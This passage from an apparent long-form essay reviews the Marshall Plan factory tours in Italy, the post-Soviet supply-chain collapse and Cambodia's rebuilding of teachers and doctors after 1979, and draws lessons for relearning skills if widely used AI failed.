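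Giorcelli estimates that sending managers for training raised a firm's chance of still being in business after fifteen years to 90 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the applicants left out. The trained firms' productivity was 15 per cent higher within a year and 49 per cent higher after fifteen years, and the gap was still growing. Firms that received only machines gained gradually for about ten years, then levelled off roughly 12 per cent ahead of comparable applicants.

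Firms that received both did better than the separate effects would suggest. The online appendix to Giorcelli's article gives the effects on productivity as natural logarithms. After fifteen years they come to about 0.40 for training, 0.11 for machines and 0.62 for both. If training and machines had worked independently, a firm with both would have gained

0.40 + 0.11 = 0.51,

which would make it e^0.51 ≈ 1.67 times as productive as a similar firm that received nothing. In fact it was e^0.62 ≈ 1.86 times as productive, about 12 per cent more. A new machine seems to have been worth more to a firm whose managers knew how to organise the work around it.

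Maintenance may explain part of this. Ten years is a plausible lifespan for a machine, and a summary of the research from the University of California, Los Angeles, *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfer*, suggests that Italian firms did not know how to repair foreign machines that broke down. The training covered maintenance. American experts reported that 65 per cent of the firms that received only training were maintaining their machines regularly after one year, and 87 per cent after three. Equipment that outsiders send to people who have lost a skill may likewise be useful only until it needs repair.

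The trained firms also taught their own workers, kept better track of orders and spent more on marketing. As their results improved, they could borrow more easily, opened more plants and hired professional managers from outside the owner's family. These later changes help explain why the effects of a few weeks of training were still growing fifteen years later.

Giorcelli used balance sheets, which record the value of sales rather than the quantity of goods, so higher prices could explain some of the apparent gain in productivity. When she adjusted for this in the 2016 draft, the effects were smaller but followed the same pattern over time.

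### Why the methods did not spread

Firms that had not taken part learned very little from those that had. This is surprising, since Training Within Industry had made the suppliers and customers of American firms more productive too. Giorcelli suggests several reasons in an article for Microeconomic Insights, *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*. Other firms may not have heard about the new methods, may have doubted they were profitable, or may not have known how to introduce them without American help. The trained firms had no reason to explain their business to competitors. People also seldom changed jobs, and 88 per cent of the managers who went to the United States were still at the same firm fifteen years later.

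A few people or firms that keep working without AI might preserve a skill without passing it on. A firm that could still do the work after AI failed would have an advantage over its competitors, and might prefer to keep it. Governments could pay such firms to teach, or place trainees with them, much as the productivity centres arranged tours of American plants.

Some of the firms that most needed help did not ask for it. The 2,441 eligible firms that never applied were smaller and less productive on average, and families managed 67 per cent of them, compared with 27 per cent of applicants. Yet among the firms that took part, training helped the less productive ones most, while machines on their own mainly helped firms that were already doing well.

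### Catching up with the hosts

Giorcelli's 2019 results show that trained firms came to outperform other Italian firms, but not whether they approached the American standard. Her 2023 paper compares the Italian firms that sent managers with the 2,638 American firms that hosted them. The American firms were much bigger, with 1951 sales averaging about $10 million in 2020 dollars, compared with $1 million for the Italian firms.

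The Italian firms had been falling further behind before the programme. Over the ten years after it, their productivity grew 7.8 per cent more than the hosts', and by 1960 far fewer of them were very unproductive. The paper's conclusion gives the figure as 7.8 per cent a year, but this is probably a mistake, because the underlying estimate compares the average gap after the programme with the average gap before it. A relative gain of 7.8 per cent a year would have more than doubled the Italian firms' productivity relative to the hosts' in a decade.

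Italian firms were not assigned to hosts at random, so Giorcelli treats the result as a correlation. The firms might also have caught up without training as they recovered from the war. When she accounted for the general recovery using applicants that had missed out because of the budget cut, the estimate hardly changed.

### How much the aid mattered

Technical assistance cannot explain Italy's recovery from the war. According to Giorcelli's 2016 draft, Italian industrial production and income per person had passed their 1938 levels by 1951, and the first managers did not leave for the United States until 1952. Only 532 of about 606,000 Italian manufacturers sent managers under the programme. Most of the 606,000 were tiny workshops, but the trained firms were still too few to have much effect on the whole economy.

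Historians also disagree about how much the rest of the Marshall Plan mattered, a debate Ritschl (2008) reviews in the EH.Net encyclopedia. American aid hardly exceeded 2.5 per cent of the recipients' national income and made up less than 20 per cent of their investment. Alan Milward argued in 1984 that recovery was well under way before the aid began and that Europeans had almost finished replacing the factories and equipment lost in the war. In 1993, Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen also judged that the aid's direct effect on investment was modest, but they gave more weight to its conditions, which encouraged governments to free prices and trade and to bring their finances under control.

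The size of the recovery depends partly on the starting point. *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2023) reports that Italy's industrial production in 1945 was 66 per cent lower than in 1938. Giorcelli's 2016 draft gives the same figure as 34 per cent of the 1938 level. For Europe as a whole, her 2023 paper gives a range of 29 to 37 per cent of 1938 production, a fall of roughly two-thirds. Total income had fallen less, by 32 to 41 per cent. Growth measured from 1945 also includes whatever Europeans achieved in the three years before the Marshall Plan started.

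Between 80 and 90 per cent of Italy's industrial capacity survived the war, but production had fallen much further than the damage to factories would suggest. The war had also damaged 70 per cent of the roads and left 45 per cent of the railways unusable, so firms struggled to obtain materials and deliver goods. Relatively little aid might do a lot of good if it repaired the transport links that idle factories needed.

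Bianchi and Giorcelli find some evidence that Marshall Plan reconstruction aid raised farm output in Italy. About three-quarters of the aid to Italy went into rebuilding public infrastructure, and over half of that went to roads and railways. Provinces with heavier war damage received more money, but the damage could have been related to their economic prospects. To avoid this problem, the study used damage from Allied bombing after Italy's surrender in September 1943, when the targets depended mainly on where the armies were fighting. Provinces that received more reconstruction money because of this bombing later produced 10 to 20 per cent more of the major crops. The gains appeared only once the first new infrastructure was finished and were largest for fruit that spoils quickly, as one would expect if better transport was the reason.

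That evidence concerns differences between Italian provinces, so it does not refute Milward's view of Europe as a whole. But it suggests that aid's share of national income is a poor measure of what it can do. This is also true of technical assistance, which cost little and had large effects on the firms it reached.

Ritschl thinks the Marshall Plan mattered mainly because it made a political settlement possible. Before it, the United States was shipping coal, steel and machinery to Europe while German heavy industry, which had traditionally exported such goods, ran far below capacity. France and other neighbours feared a strong Germany, and Germany owed large war debts. The United States linked aid to an agreement on German reconstruction and postponed the question of the debts, which allowed German exports to replace American deliveries. On this account, Western Europe already had much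 of the industry it needed to rebuild but lacked permission to use it.

### Lost buildings and lost people

Western Europe had lost buildings and transport more than skills. Many skilled people had died, but most industries still had managers, engineers and workers who knew their trades. The Marshall Plan therefore provides little evidence of how quickly a country could recover if it lost its skills but kept its buildings.

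Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings on German and Austrian science departments. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933 onwards, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. Both kinds of loss varied between departments, so Waldinger could estimate their effects separately. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's research output by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely departments typically differ), compared with about 0.05 for losing 10 per cent of its buildings. The effect of losing scientists persisted in the long run, while the effect of losing buildings did not.

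People were about four times as important as buildings in the short run, and much harder to replace. The damaged departments did not fully recover, even though other universities still had scientists who could teach or move. But scientific research depends unusually heavily on a few exceptional people, and Waldinger found that losing leading scientists did particular harm. Most work that people might delegate to AI is more ordinary. Workers who had lost their skills would also still be available for retraining, whereas most of the dismissed scientists never returned.

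The American tours show that skills can spread quickly between countries, but the visitors already ran working factories. They mostly learned better ways to organise work that their employees could already do. The factory performance reports were also written for readers who knew their industry. Experienced managers can learn a great deal from a few weeks of visits, but people who had forgotten the work itself would probably need something closer to an apprenticeship, with far more time from each teacher.

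However, most of the Europeans were learning methods they had never used, as were the newcomers in American aircraft plants, and the Europeans also had to adapt those methods to smaller firms and markets. People relearning their old work after a failure of AI would recover methods that had already suited their country.

The programme also depended on a very large number of skilled hosts. It had about five American hosts for each Italian firm that sent managers, and Italy was only one of the countries taking part. American factories had come through the war undamaged and had methods worth copying. Hosts that had delegated the same work to AI would have little to demonstrate.

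Hosts also need a reason to help. The United States had several, including stopping the spread of communism and selling more goods in Europe. Even so, it cut the Italian programme to five provinces when a war elsewhere became more urgent. If AI failed in every country at once, governments with skilled people would probably want them at home first.

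## The post-Soviet collapse: supply links broken in every industry

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. In most of the fifteen countries that replaced it, production fell in nearly every industry and kept falling for years, even though the factories were undamaged and the workers still had most of their skills. Hamburg had recovered within months after losing half of its buildings, but many firms in the former Soviet republics had lost the suppliers and customers they depended on.

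### How far output fell

*The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism* (Åslund, 2001) reproduces official figures for the fall in gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what a country produces) from 1989 to each country's lowest point: 39.8 per cent in Russia (1998), 54 per cent in Ukraine (1999) and 33.6 per cent in Estonia (1994).

Even the official figures differ. Yearly growth rates from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which Åslund also prints, imply falls of about 45, 63 and 38 per cent. By the same rates, Estonia's output in 1999 was 82 per cent of its 1990 level, Russia's 59 per cent and Ukraine's 38 per cent. Estonia regained its 1990 level in the early 2000s and Russia in about 2007. Ukraine still had not done so when Russia invaded in 2022. Italy, by comparison, passed its prewar output within six years of the end of the Second World War.

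### One supplier for each part

Blanchard and Kremer (1997), in *Disorganization*, trace much of the collapse to how Soviet planners organised industry. Many firms had, or knew of, only one supplier for an important input and only one buyer for what they made. In a market economy, a sole supplier's profits attract competitors, but central planning had no such mechanism.

Planners also ran supply chains across the borders between republics, according to *New EHES Working paper* (2014), a summary of research by the economist Marvin Suesse. The republics did 90 per cent of their trade with one another, according to Åslund. After 1991 a factory's only supplier might therefore be in a foreign country.

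While the planners had power, they could order a supplier to deliver. A manager who needed an engine part might have a friend in the ministry who made sure it came. The end of planning removed this authority, and the usual substitutes took time to develop. Entrepreneurs could quickly open shops, but they could not quickly create a second maker of a specialised part. Courts were weak, and many firms were so close to bankruptcy that suing them was pointless. Suppliers also had little reason to protect a long relationship with a customer that might soon close. Some Soviet firms had guarded against missed deliveries by producing things for themselves, including one industrial firm that built pigpens to feed its workers, but these were often the wrong things for the new conditions.

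### How one missing supplier stops production

Blanchard and Kremer model a state firm that needs *n* inputs, each from a different supplier. If it gets all of them, it makes *n* units of output worth 1 each. If any is missing, it makes nothing. Each supplier has another option, such as selling its materials abroad or making something simpler with them. The value of this option is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *c*, and only the supplier knows it. Suppliers who ask for more money may be bluffing, so the firm offers them all the same price, *p*, and they can take it or leave it.

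A supplier accepts if *p* is higher than its outside offer. As long as *p* is no more than *c*, the probability of this is *p*/*c*, and the probability that all *n* suppliers accept is (*p*/*c*)^*n*. The firm's expected profit is therefore

*n*(1 − *p*) × (*p*/*c*)^*n*.

A higher price makes production more likely but leaves less profit from it. The firm does best to offer *n*/(*n* + 1), or *c* if that is lower, since no supplier needs more than *c*. The chance that production goes ahead is then

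*P* = [min(1, *n*/((*n* + 1)*c*))]^*n*.

If *c* is 1.2, the average outside offer is 0.6, well below the 1 that each input can produce in the state firm. The maker of a simple product with 2 inputs offers each supplier 0.67. Each accepts with a probability of 56 per cent, so both accept and production goes ahead 31 per cent of the time. The maker of a complex product with 20 inputs offers each supplier 0.95, which raises the probability that each accepts to 79 per cent. But all 20 have to accept, and the chance of that is only 1 per cent.

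Suppliers who leave still produce something elsewhere, so total output falls by less than the state firm's output. The model gives these results for three values of *c*, with total output as a share of its level before suppliers had outside offers worth taking:

| Best outside offer, *c* | 2 inputs: chance of production | 2 inputs: total output | 20 inputs: chance of production | 20 inputs: total output |
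|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 55% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 80% | 38% | 70% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 81% | 1% | 61% |

Production of the simple product falters first because its maker offers a lower price. Production of the complex product holds up longer, then collapses suddenly. In the model, complex industries therefore do worse only once outside offers have become fairly good.

A similar problem arises when a good passes through a chain of *n* firms and each must do its work before it bargains with the next. If every pair splits the gains equally, only (1/2)^*n* of the final price is left to pay for the raw material. That share is a quarter with two firms and less than a thousandth with ten, so almost any other use for the material would pay better. Firms could avoid this by signing contracts in advance, if someone enforced them.

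Blanchard and Kremer apply the same kind of reasoning to a firm's most important workers, who must decide whether to leave before they know what their colleagues will do. Suppose the firm produces 1 unit per worker if all stay, but only 0.2 if it has to replace even one. When the best outside offer is 1.01, expected output per worker is 0.92 with two key workers and 0.21 with three. The chance that one will leave makes staying less worthwhile for the others, so they become more likely to leave too. A firm can lose a capable team this way even though every member would have earned more if all had stayed.

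Blanchard and Kremer were writing only about the end of central planning, but a general failure of AI could cause similar trouble even if people had kept their skills. If AI systems had been choosing suppliers, agreeing prices and tracking deliveries for most firms, managers might not know whom to contact.

### Whether complex industries fell further

To test the model, Blanchard and Kremer collected output figures for 159 goods in nine countries, mostly from 1992 to 1994. Seven of the countries were former Soviet republics, and the others were Albania and Macedonia. They measured complexity using a table of what Russian industries bought from one another in 1990. If φ*ⱼ* is the share of an industry's inputs that comes from industry *j*, its complexity is

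1 − Σφ*ⱼ*².

An industry with a single input has a complexity score of 0, one with two equal inputs scores 0.5, and one with ten equal inputs scores 0.9. Medical equipment scored 0.94, bread 0.34 and cotton products 0.19. Some scores were implausible, such as logging's, which was higher than railway equipment's.

Output fell by 46 per cent on average, and roughly 3 to 8 percentage points further for goods that were one standard deviation more complex (0.16 on the index). The lower estimate allows for durability, because many complex goods are also durable, and people put off buying durable goods in any recession. The difference is fairly small beside the average fall, so either other causes were more important or disorganization also did a lot of damage to simple industries. The index is a crude measure of how many suppliers a firm could not replace, which may have hidden some of the effect.

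Marin and Schnitzer reproduced the result in *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, using data on 165 barter deals in Ukraine in 1997. They see barter as partly a solution to the problem, because goods could act as security when firms could not enforce debts.

Surveys of firms give more direct evidence of broken supply links. In the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland, no more than 11 per cent of manufacturers reported shortages of materials in any survey between 1992 and early 1996. In Russia, 82 per cent of industrial firms reported shortages in 1991, when the state still controlled most prices, and 46 per cent in 1992, after it had freed them. The share then fell to around 20 per cent and stayed there until 1995. In Kyrgyzstan in 1993, shortages were the main problem for between 26 and 63 per cent of firms, depending on the industry.

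*Breaking the Unbreakable Union* (Suesse, 2018) finds that trade between the Soviet republics dropped sharply in the late 1980s and early 1990s as secession became more likely. Regional leaders had an incentive to restrict trade with other republics once their own might soon be independent. Suesse argues that this helps explain why Soviet output fell so severely. The pattern holds when Suesse uses instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating cause from correlation. An earlier version of the paper stresses that the economy was splitting along its internal borders before the union officially dissolved.

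But borders were probably only part of the problem. In the Kyrgyz survey, industries that bought more of their materials from abroad were no more likely than others to report shortages. Blanchard and Kremer take this as a sign that links within the country had broken too.

### How much of the collapse was real

Åslund, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that bad statistics created much of the apparent collapse. He would count only the fall after 1991, since the earlier decline happened under communism. He also thinks Soviet figures exaggerated output by about 5 per cent, because managers earned bonuses for producing more. After 1991, firms instead hid output to avoid tax. By the estimates he uses, the unofficial economy in the former Soviet countries grew from 12 per cent of GDP in 1989 to 36 per cent in 1994. Including it raises Russia's 1995 GDP from 49 to 74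 per cent of the 1989 level, and Ukraine's from 39 to 67 per cent. Estonia's stays at about 69 per cent.

Åslund thinks some Soviet output was never worth counting. Factories turned excellent fish into canned food that was often inedible, and statisticians counted the canning as an addition to the country's wealth. He estimates that unsalable goods made up around 20 per cent of GDP in most communist countries. After these corrections, and another for subsidies hidden in trade, he finds no fall in output in Russia or Estonia between 1991 and 1995.

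Åslund's largest correction for Russia and Ukraine assumes that electricity use rises and falls with output, so if official GDP falls much further than electricity use, it treats the difference as hidden production. But he also writes that energy use per unit of output at first rose everywhere. If so, the correction counts some wasted electricity as hidden production.

His point about unsalable goods is stronger. Between 1991 and 1996, Russian output fell by 57 per cent in civilian machine-building but by 84 per cent in light industry, which mainly makes textiles, clothes and shoes. Complexity cannot easily explain light industry's larger fall, since cotton, wool and silk products all score low on Blanchard and Kremer's index. The fall makes more sense if people had bought Soviet clothes only because they could get no others.

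Gaddy and Ickes (2001) note in *How to Think About the Post-Soviet Output Fall* that economists using much the same data have reached opposite conclusions. Some estimates lie between Åslund's and the official ones. *How Large Was the Output Collapse in Russia?* reconciles the production and consumption figures, and concludes that Russian GDP fell by no more than a third and that households lost much less. An estimate that Blanchard and Kremer quote puts the fall for the former Soviet Union at 35 per cent between 1989 and 1994, and a fall of about a third would still be a severe depression.

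### Arms, subsidies and policy

Part of the real fall in output had little to do with supply links. Åslund estimates that the Soviet Union spent about a quarter of its GDP on the military in the late 1980s. The Russian government quickly cut this to about 3 per cent. A tank factory would then have lost its main customer even if all its suppliers were still willing to deliver.

In the surveys that Blanchard and Kremer use, only 4 per cent of Russian firms said in 1991 that low demand limited their production, but 51 per cent said so in 1992. From 1993 onwards, firms most often complained of a lack of money. Disorganization therefore seems to explain more of the early fall in output than of the low output in later years.

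Several republics also lost subsidies. Russia, Turkmenistan and Kazakhstan had sold the others cheap energy and raw materials and overpaid for their manufactured goods. In 1990 these hidden subsidies were worth 12.7 per cent of GDP to Estonia and 16.1 per cent to Moldova, but only 2.6 per cent to Ukraine. Ukraine's subsidy was too small to explain why it did so much worse than Estonia. Russia continued some of this help after independence, but its credits and cheap exports to other former republics cost 22.5 per cent of its GDP in 1992, which it could not afford for long.

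Policy may explain more of that difference, although economists disagree about which policies helped. In Åslund's corrected figures, countries that reformed further did better, and Belarus, which reformed cautiously, was among the worst performers. Blanchard and Kremer's model provides a limited argument for moving slowly, because suppliers have more reason to stay with state firms if the government promises to keep those firms going for a time. China kept political control and delivery quotas during its reforms, and its output rose. But China also had many small factories and simpler industries, and so fewer delicate supply chains to protect. Blanchard and Kremer opposed subsidies for state firms because these would slow the growth of new firms. By 1997 they thought it was probably too late to restore the old networks in most of the former Soviet Union.

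### What the outside world supplied

The rest of the world still had working suppliers, customers and managers. Imports could replace a missing supplier or push a monopolist to offer better terms, which is partly why Poland opened its economy to foreign trade in 1990. The share of Polish firms saying that shortages of supplies or workers limited their production fell from 62 per cent in October 1989 to 10 per cent by April 1990. Foreign investors also had cash, and a firm that can guarantee wages and pay suppliers on delivery gives workers and suppliers a reason to stay.

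Western customers also replaced some of the lost markets. Hungary's exports to its former communist partners fell by 60 per cent between 1988 and 1992, while its exports to the West rose by 60 per cent. By 1994 Estonia and Latvia were selling the European Union as large a share of their exports as economists would expect from the size and location of their economies. Åslund credits their early removal of trade barriers. Russia, Ukraine and most of the other republics were slower to reform trade and payments and continued to trade heavily with one another.

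Being close to the West probably helped too. Blanchard and Kremer suggest that countries further away got less help from foreign firms, and that many Soviet republics were more specialised than Poland or the Czech Republic, though they call this speculation. Intact industries abroad are also of limited use to a country that has little to offer them. *Transforming the Old into a Foundation for the New*, a World Bank paper by Ellerman and Kreacic (2002), reports that foreign investors showed little interest in Moldova because they had better opportunities elsewhere.

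### The plan to repeat the factory tours

Management methods were harder to import than goods. James Silberman, whose factory surveys had led to the Marshall Plan tours, wanted to repeat the programme in the East. In a 1991 interview, transcribed in the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's *James Silberman* (2020), he recalled that in 1948 he had hoped to send enough teams to reach every British and French factory with fifty or more workers. In January 1993, he and Mark Dutz presented a plan for Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, which they published as *Building Capabilities* (Dutz and Silberman, 1994). *Marshall Plan productivity assistance* (Silberman, Weiss and Dutz, 1996) again presented the original programme as a precedent for the former Soviet Union. *A Marshall Plan for the East* (Eichengreen, 1993) noted that many observers doubted a new Marshall Plan would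 work there.

The programmes that followed were much smaller than the original, which had brought some 24,000 Europeans to the United States. The largest for Russia, the Productivity Enhancement Program, started in 1996. Groups of ten managers spent three or four weeks visiting about a dozen American firms in their own industry. Cheesemakers went to Wisconsin and chicken farmers to Arkansas, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty Years Later, Marshall's Legacy Lives*. Nearly 1,000 managers had taken part by 1999, and the total later reached 3,500, according to the newspaper Business Record.

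Lehmann (1999), in *Executive Summary of the Productivity Enhancement Program Evaluation*, surveyed 445 of the participants for the American government. They said that the training had raised production by 13 to 21 per cent on average, depending on the type of firm. Lehmann did not compare their firms with similar ones that had sent no one, so the programme's effect on production is much less certain than that of the Italian tours. Many participants found it hard to introduce new methods without changing jobs, and advice that assumed American banks and taxes was useless in Russia.

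In Ukraine, a retired computer executive named Leland Cole set up a similar programme after reading an article in *Foreign Affairs* that recommended Marshall Plan methods, according to Harvard Magazine's *Economic Initiator* (2007). It took 112 managers from the Kharkiv region on seven tours over three years. Cole, in *MTM Productivity Study Tour Program for Kharkiv, Ukraine*, reports that some firms doubled their sales, but he was describing his own programme and gives no figures for firms that did not take part. In one simple change, food processors moved their cooling equipment from the floor to the ceiling, which saved space and an estimated 30 per cent of the energy. Regional officials joined some tours, and one persuaded the regional government to relax its control of bread prices.

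Moldova's programme departed furthest from the original. Former Soviet managers had often insisted on visiting the most advanced Western countries, then decided that nothing they saw would work at home without the same expensive machines. Ellerman and Kreacic compare these trips to science fiction. Moldova's restructuring agency, ARIA, instead sent managers to Poland, Hungary, Slovenia and the Czech Republic, which had recently gone through a similar change. When the managers came home, they had to give lectures and write articles so that other firms could learn from the trips. After a failure of AI, the most useful teachers might also be people who had just relearned a job, rather than those who had never stopped doing it.

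ARIA helped restructure about 90 firms. They had started out worse off than comparable Moldovan firms, but by the end of 1999 they were more productive. But ARIA had chosen struggling firms that showed some initiative, and such firms might have improved more than others anyway.

The agency also arranged for skilled Moldovan workers to spend six months in Slovenian factories, at more than five times their usual pay. Workers who had gone several times often said that they already knew most of the technology, but that working as part of a team and considering how their decisions affected other people's work had been new to them. One said that at home he had only ever thought, "It won't be my problem." Earlier, in 1994, while the World Bank was preparing the project that set up ARIA, its team leader and a University of Massachusetts professor presented a Japanese system for improving workplaces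 to more than a hundred senior managers, and only one grasped the idea. The system began to catch on after a few dozen workers had returned from placements abroad, and more than twenty firms eventually adopted it.

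## Cambodia after 1979: rebuilding with few teachers in any field

Cambodia lost workers in nearly every profession at once, whereas workers in the former Soviet republics kept most of their skills when their factories lost suppliers and customers. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement that took power in April 1975, closed the schools and sent almost everyone to work in the fields. They distrusted educated people and often killed them. A Vietnamese invasion drove them from the capital, Phnom Penh, in January 1979. By then, according to *Education Under Occupation* (Clayton, 1999), between one and two million people had died out of a population of about seven million.

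### Counting the survivors

Estimates of the share of teachers who survived range from about an eighth to about a third. The most detailed count, in Country Studies' *Education*, a Library of Congress survey, seems to come from unnamed Soviet sources. It lists 50 survivors among 725 university instructors, 207 among 2,300 secondary teachers and 2,717 among 21,311 primary teachers, or 12 per cent altogether. The survey also reports that about 5,000 of more than 20,000 teachers remained. In 1987 Cambodia's minister of education said that 7,000 of 22,000 teachers had survived and that 5,000 of the survivors had returned to teaching.

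Some of the lower figures may therefore include only the teachers who came back to work, not survivors who did something else or fled to Thailand. The Soviet figure of 207 secondary teachers is suspiciously close to the 206 who were working in lower secondary schools in 1979–80.

The People's Republic of Kampuchea, the government that Vietnam installed in 1979, produced many of the other estimates. Clayton describes it as "extremely hostile toward the Khmer Rouge" in an earlier article, *Building the New Cambodia* (1998), and it had an obvious reason to make the losses look as large as possible. He also notes that the historians Michael Vickery and David Ayres consider the usual accounts too one-sided, because violence and destruction varied widely between regions and over time.

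Cambodia had about 450 doctors before 1975. Cultural Survival reports that 45 survived and that 20 of them left the country, while The Cambodia Daily's *Diplomats Recall Cambodia After the Khmer Rouge* puts the number of survivors at perhaps 48. Only 26 pharmacists and 28 dentists remained. The best indication of the loss of engineers is that one teacher survived from the Khmer-Soviet Friendship Higher Technical Institute, where many engineers had trained.

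Students who had begun their training before 1975 were the other possible source of professionals. Cultural Survival reports that 728 medical students survived, but *Is enhancing the professionalism of healthcare providers critical to tackling antimicrobial resistance* gives 128, so one of these is probably a misprint. The medical faculty had trained 352 doctors by 1987. Clayton writes that it took its first new students in the mid-1980s and that the course lasted six years, so most of the 352 must have started before the Khmer Rouge took over. This makes 728 the more likely figure.

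That casts doubt on a Ministry of Education statistic, repeated in The Diplomat (2018), that 96 per cent of higher education students were killed. Cambodia had nearly 9,000 university students in 1970. If enrolment stayed near that level, the statistic would mean that only about 360 students survived across all subjects.

### Schools taught by anyone who could read

In early 1979 people returning to Phnom Penh had to camp outside the city, because Vietnamese soldiers were guarding it. Officials searched the camps for former teachers, lawyers and civil servants. Recruits took a literacy test and a course in socialism, and in return could choose a house in the empty city. The country had no currency until 1980, so the state paid them in rice.

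There were far too few former teachers, so the new Ministry of Education took almost anyone who could read. Im Sethy, who later became education minister, recalled recruiting even "oxcart pullers returning to Phnom Penh", according to The Phnom Penh Post's *minister touts school gains*. The slogan was "those who know more teach those who know less". New teachers got two weeks to a month of training, according to Northern Illinois University's *Education in Cambodia*, then taught in leaf shacks or under trees. A senior official told Out, in *Strategies and Policies for Basic Education in Cambodia*, that the job had no formal requirements and that the ministry just tried to open schools, whatever their quality.

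The ministry's figures for the first year and for four years later are:

| Level | Pupils, 1979–80 | Teachers, 1979–80 | Pupils, 1983–84 | Teachers, 1983–84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary (grades 1–4) | 947,317 | 21,605 | 1,542,825 | 33,479 |
| Lower secondary (grades 5–7) | 5,104 | 206 | 146,865 | 4,329 |
| Upper secondary (grades 8–10) | 301 | 20 | 6,969 | 277 |

Within a year Cambodia had as many primary teachers as before the Khmer Rouge, and nearly as many pupils. If 5,000 former teachers had returned by then, more than three-quarters of those teaching had never taught before.

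Secondary education took much longer to rebuild, because it needed people who knew the subjects. The country had 5,405 secondary pupils in the first year. In the mid-1980s the syllabus called for four hours a week of Russian, German or Vietnamese, but there was still nobody to teach them. By 1989, according to Out, lower secondary schools had about 240,000 pupils and primary schools 1.3 million. Primary enrolment may have fallen since 1983–84 because older children who had missed school under the Khmer Rouge had caught up.

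The quality of teaching recovered far more slowly than the number of teachers. In 1998, nearly twenty years after the first short courses, 77 per cent of teachers had gone no further than lower secondary school and another 6 per cent had only a primary education. Only 3 per cent had attended university or college. The government claimed in 1987 that 83 per cent of the population could read and write. But in 2000, researchers gave adults a written test rather than relying on self-reports, and classed 37 per cent as literate, 27 per cent as semi-literate and 36 per cent as completely illiterate.

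Barely trained teachers were only part of the reason. Many of the adults who took the test had been of school age under the Khmer Rouge, and others had grown up when schools were scarce. By one estimate, 55 per cent of people were illiterate in 1966. Schools were also very poor. At the government's 1993–94 level of spending on books, each pupil would have received one book every twenty years. Even around 2002, some teachers earned as little as ten dollars a month. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Human Rights Education in Asian Schools Volume VI* (2003) describes teachers who put other jobs first to feed their families, and so had no time to prepare lessons.

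Ayres (2000), in *Anatomy of a Crisis*, a history of Cambodian education from 1953 to 1998, describes pupils without pens or books in 1993, and classrooms that were falling apart. But he disputes the common belief that Cambodia's future depends mainly on overcoming the legacy of the Khmer Rouge. Better-trained teachers would also have struggled with the pay and the book budget, which supports his view. Still, the qualifications of teachers in 1998 suggest a problem with having people who know more teach people who know less, because this method spreads a little knowledge very quickly but relies on someone to bring in the rest.

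### Doctors and health workers

In July 1979, visitors from the Red Cross and UNICEF found three doctors caring for more than 800 patients at a hospital in Phnom Penh. Half the patients were on the floor, and the hospital had no soap or surgical equipment.

The medical faculty reopened that December. Between 10 and 20 Vietnamese doctors, nearly as many as the doctors left in all of Cambodia, came to help the surviving Cambodian doctors finish training the pre-war students. The older Vietnamese doctors spoke French, the language in which the students had begun their studies, so teaching could start without a year of language lessons. Clayton reports that by 1983 the faculty had enough Cambodian doctors that it no longer needed the Vietnamese ones.

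Clinics outside the capital got their staff in much the same way as schools. Provincial health departments chose students, had them trained and sent them back to their home districts. A health manager quoted in *Evolution of policies on human resources for health* admitted that this ignored quality, but said it at least gave each local clinic one or two people with some training. The trainees' abilities varied because courses were outdated and uncoordinated and expert trainers were scarce.

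According to *A Comprehensive Framework for Human Resources for Health System Development*, the first survey of Cambodia's health workforce, in 1993, found 22,000 workers in 59 categories, almost all of them unregistered. The Ministry of Health tried to reduce the number of categories to 29. A country that trains people in a hurry may later have trouble telling which of them can do the job.

Cambodia is still short of doctors. *Strengthening Faculty Development through Regional and Global Collaboration* reports 1.1 doctors per 10,000 people, compared with a regional average of 7.7, and attributes the shortage to the Khmer Rouge. But before 1975, Cambodia had only 450 doctors for seven million people, or about 0.6 per 10,000. It now has more doctors per person than it did then but still far fewer than its neighbours, partly because it had so few to begin with.

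### Teachers from Vietnam and the Soviet Union

The United States, its allies, China and Cambodia's non-communist neighbours opposed the Vietnamese occupation and blocked development aid throughout the 1980s. Emergency agencies such as UNICEF could work in the country, but the United Nations Development Programme started no projects. Most help with higher education therefore came from Vietnam and the Soviet bloc. Clayton, who interviewed more than 50 Cambodians in the early 1990s, most of them former educators, describes the main institutes one by one:

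| Institute | Opened | Foreign teachers | Fully staffed by Cambodians | Graduates by 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, dentistry and pharmacy | 1979 | 10–20 Vietnamese | 1983 | 977 |
| Teachers' college | 1980 | About 40 Vietnamese | 1987 | 2,196 |
| Technical institute | 1981 | About 56 Soviet | Not by 1989 | 474 |
| Economics | 1984 | 35–40 Vietnamese | Not by 1989 | 400 |
| Agriculture | 1985 | About 56 Soviet | Not by 1989 | 184 |

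Medicine and teaching had an advantage because some practitioners and part-trained students had survived. The way these fields trained successors also helped them replace their foreign staff sooner. The teachers' college sent 16 graduates to Vietnam in 1981, and all were back on its staff by 1983. The technical and agricultural institutes sent people to the Soviet Union for advanced degrees, but none had returned to teach by 1989.

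Most of Cambodia's Vietnamese teachers went home with the Vietnamese army in 1989, and the Soviet teachers left soon after. The agricultural institute closed briefly in 1990, and the technical institute might have closed too if the United Nations had not brought back 28 Soviet teachers in 1991. After ten years of help, Cambodia had several hundred new engineers but still could not train more by itself.

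Altogether, 2,650 Cambodians completed degrees in communist countries between 1983 and 1989. Foreign help also brought political instruction. Vietnamese advisers wrote a Ministry of Education policy that put political training ahead of technical training, and every student at the institutes had to take five courses in subjects such as Marxist-Leninist theory. Some students believed what they were taught, while others slept through the classes. A former official told Clayton that the ministry accepted this because the embargo left it nobody else to ask for help. People who need to relearn a profession from outsiders may have little say over what else the outsiders teach.

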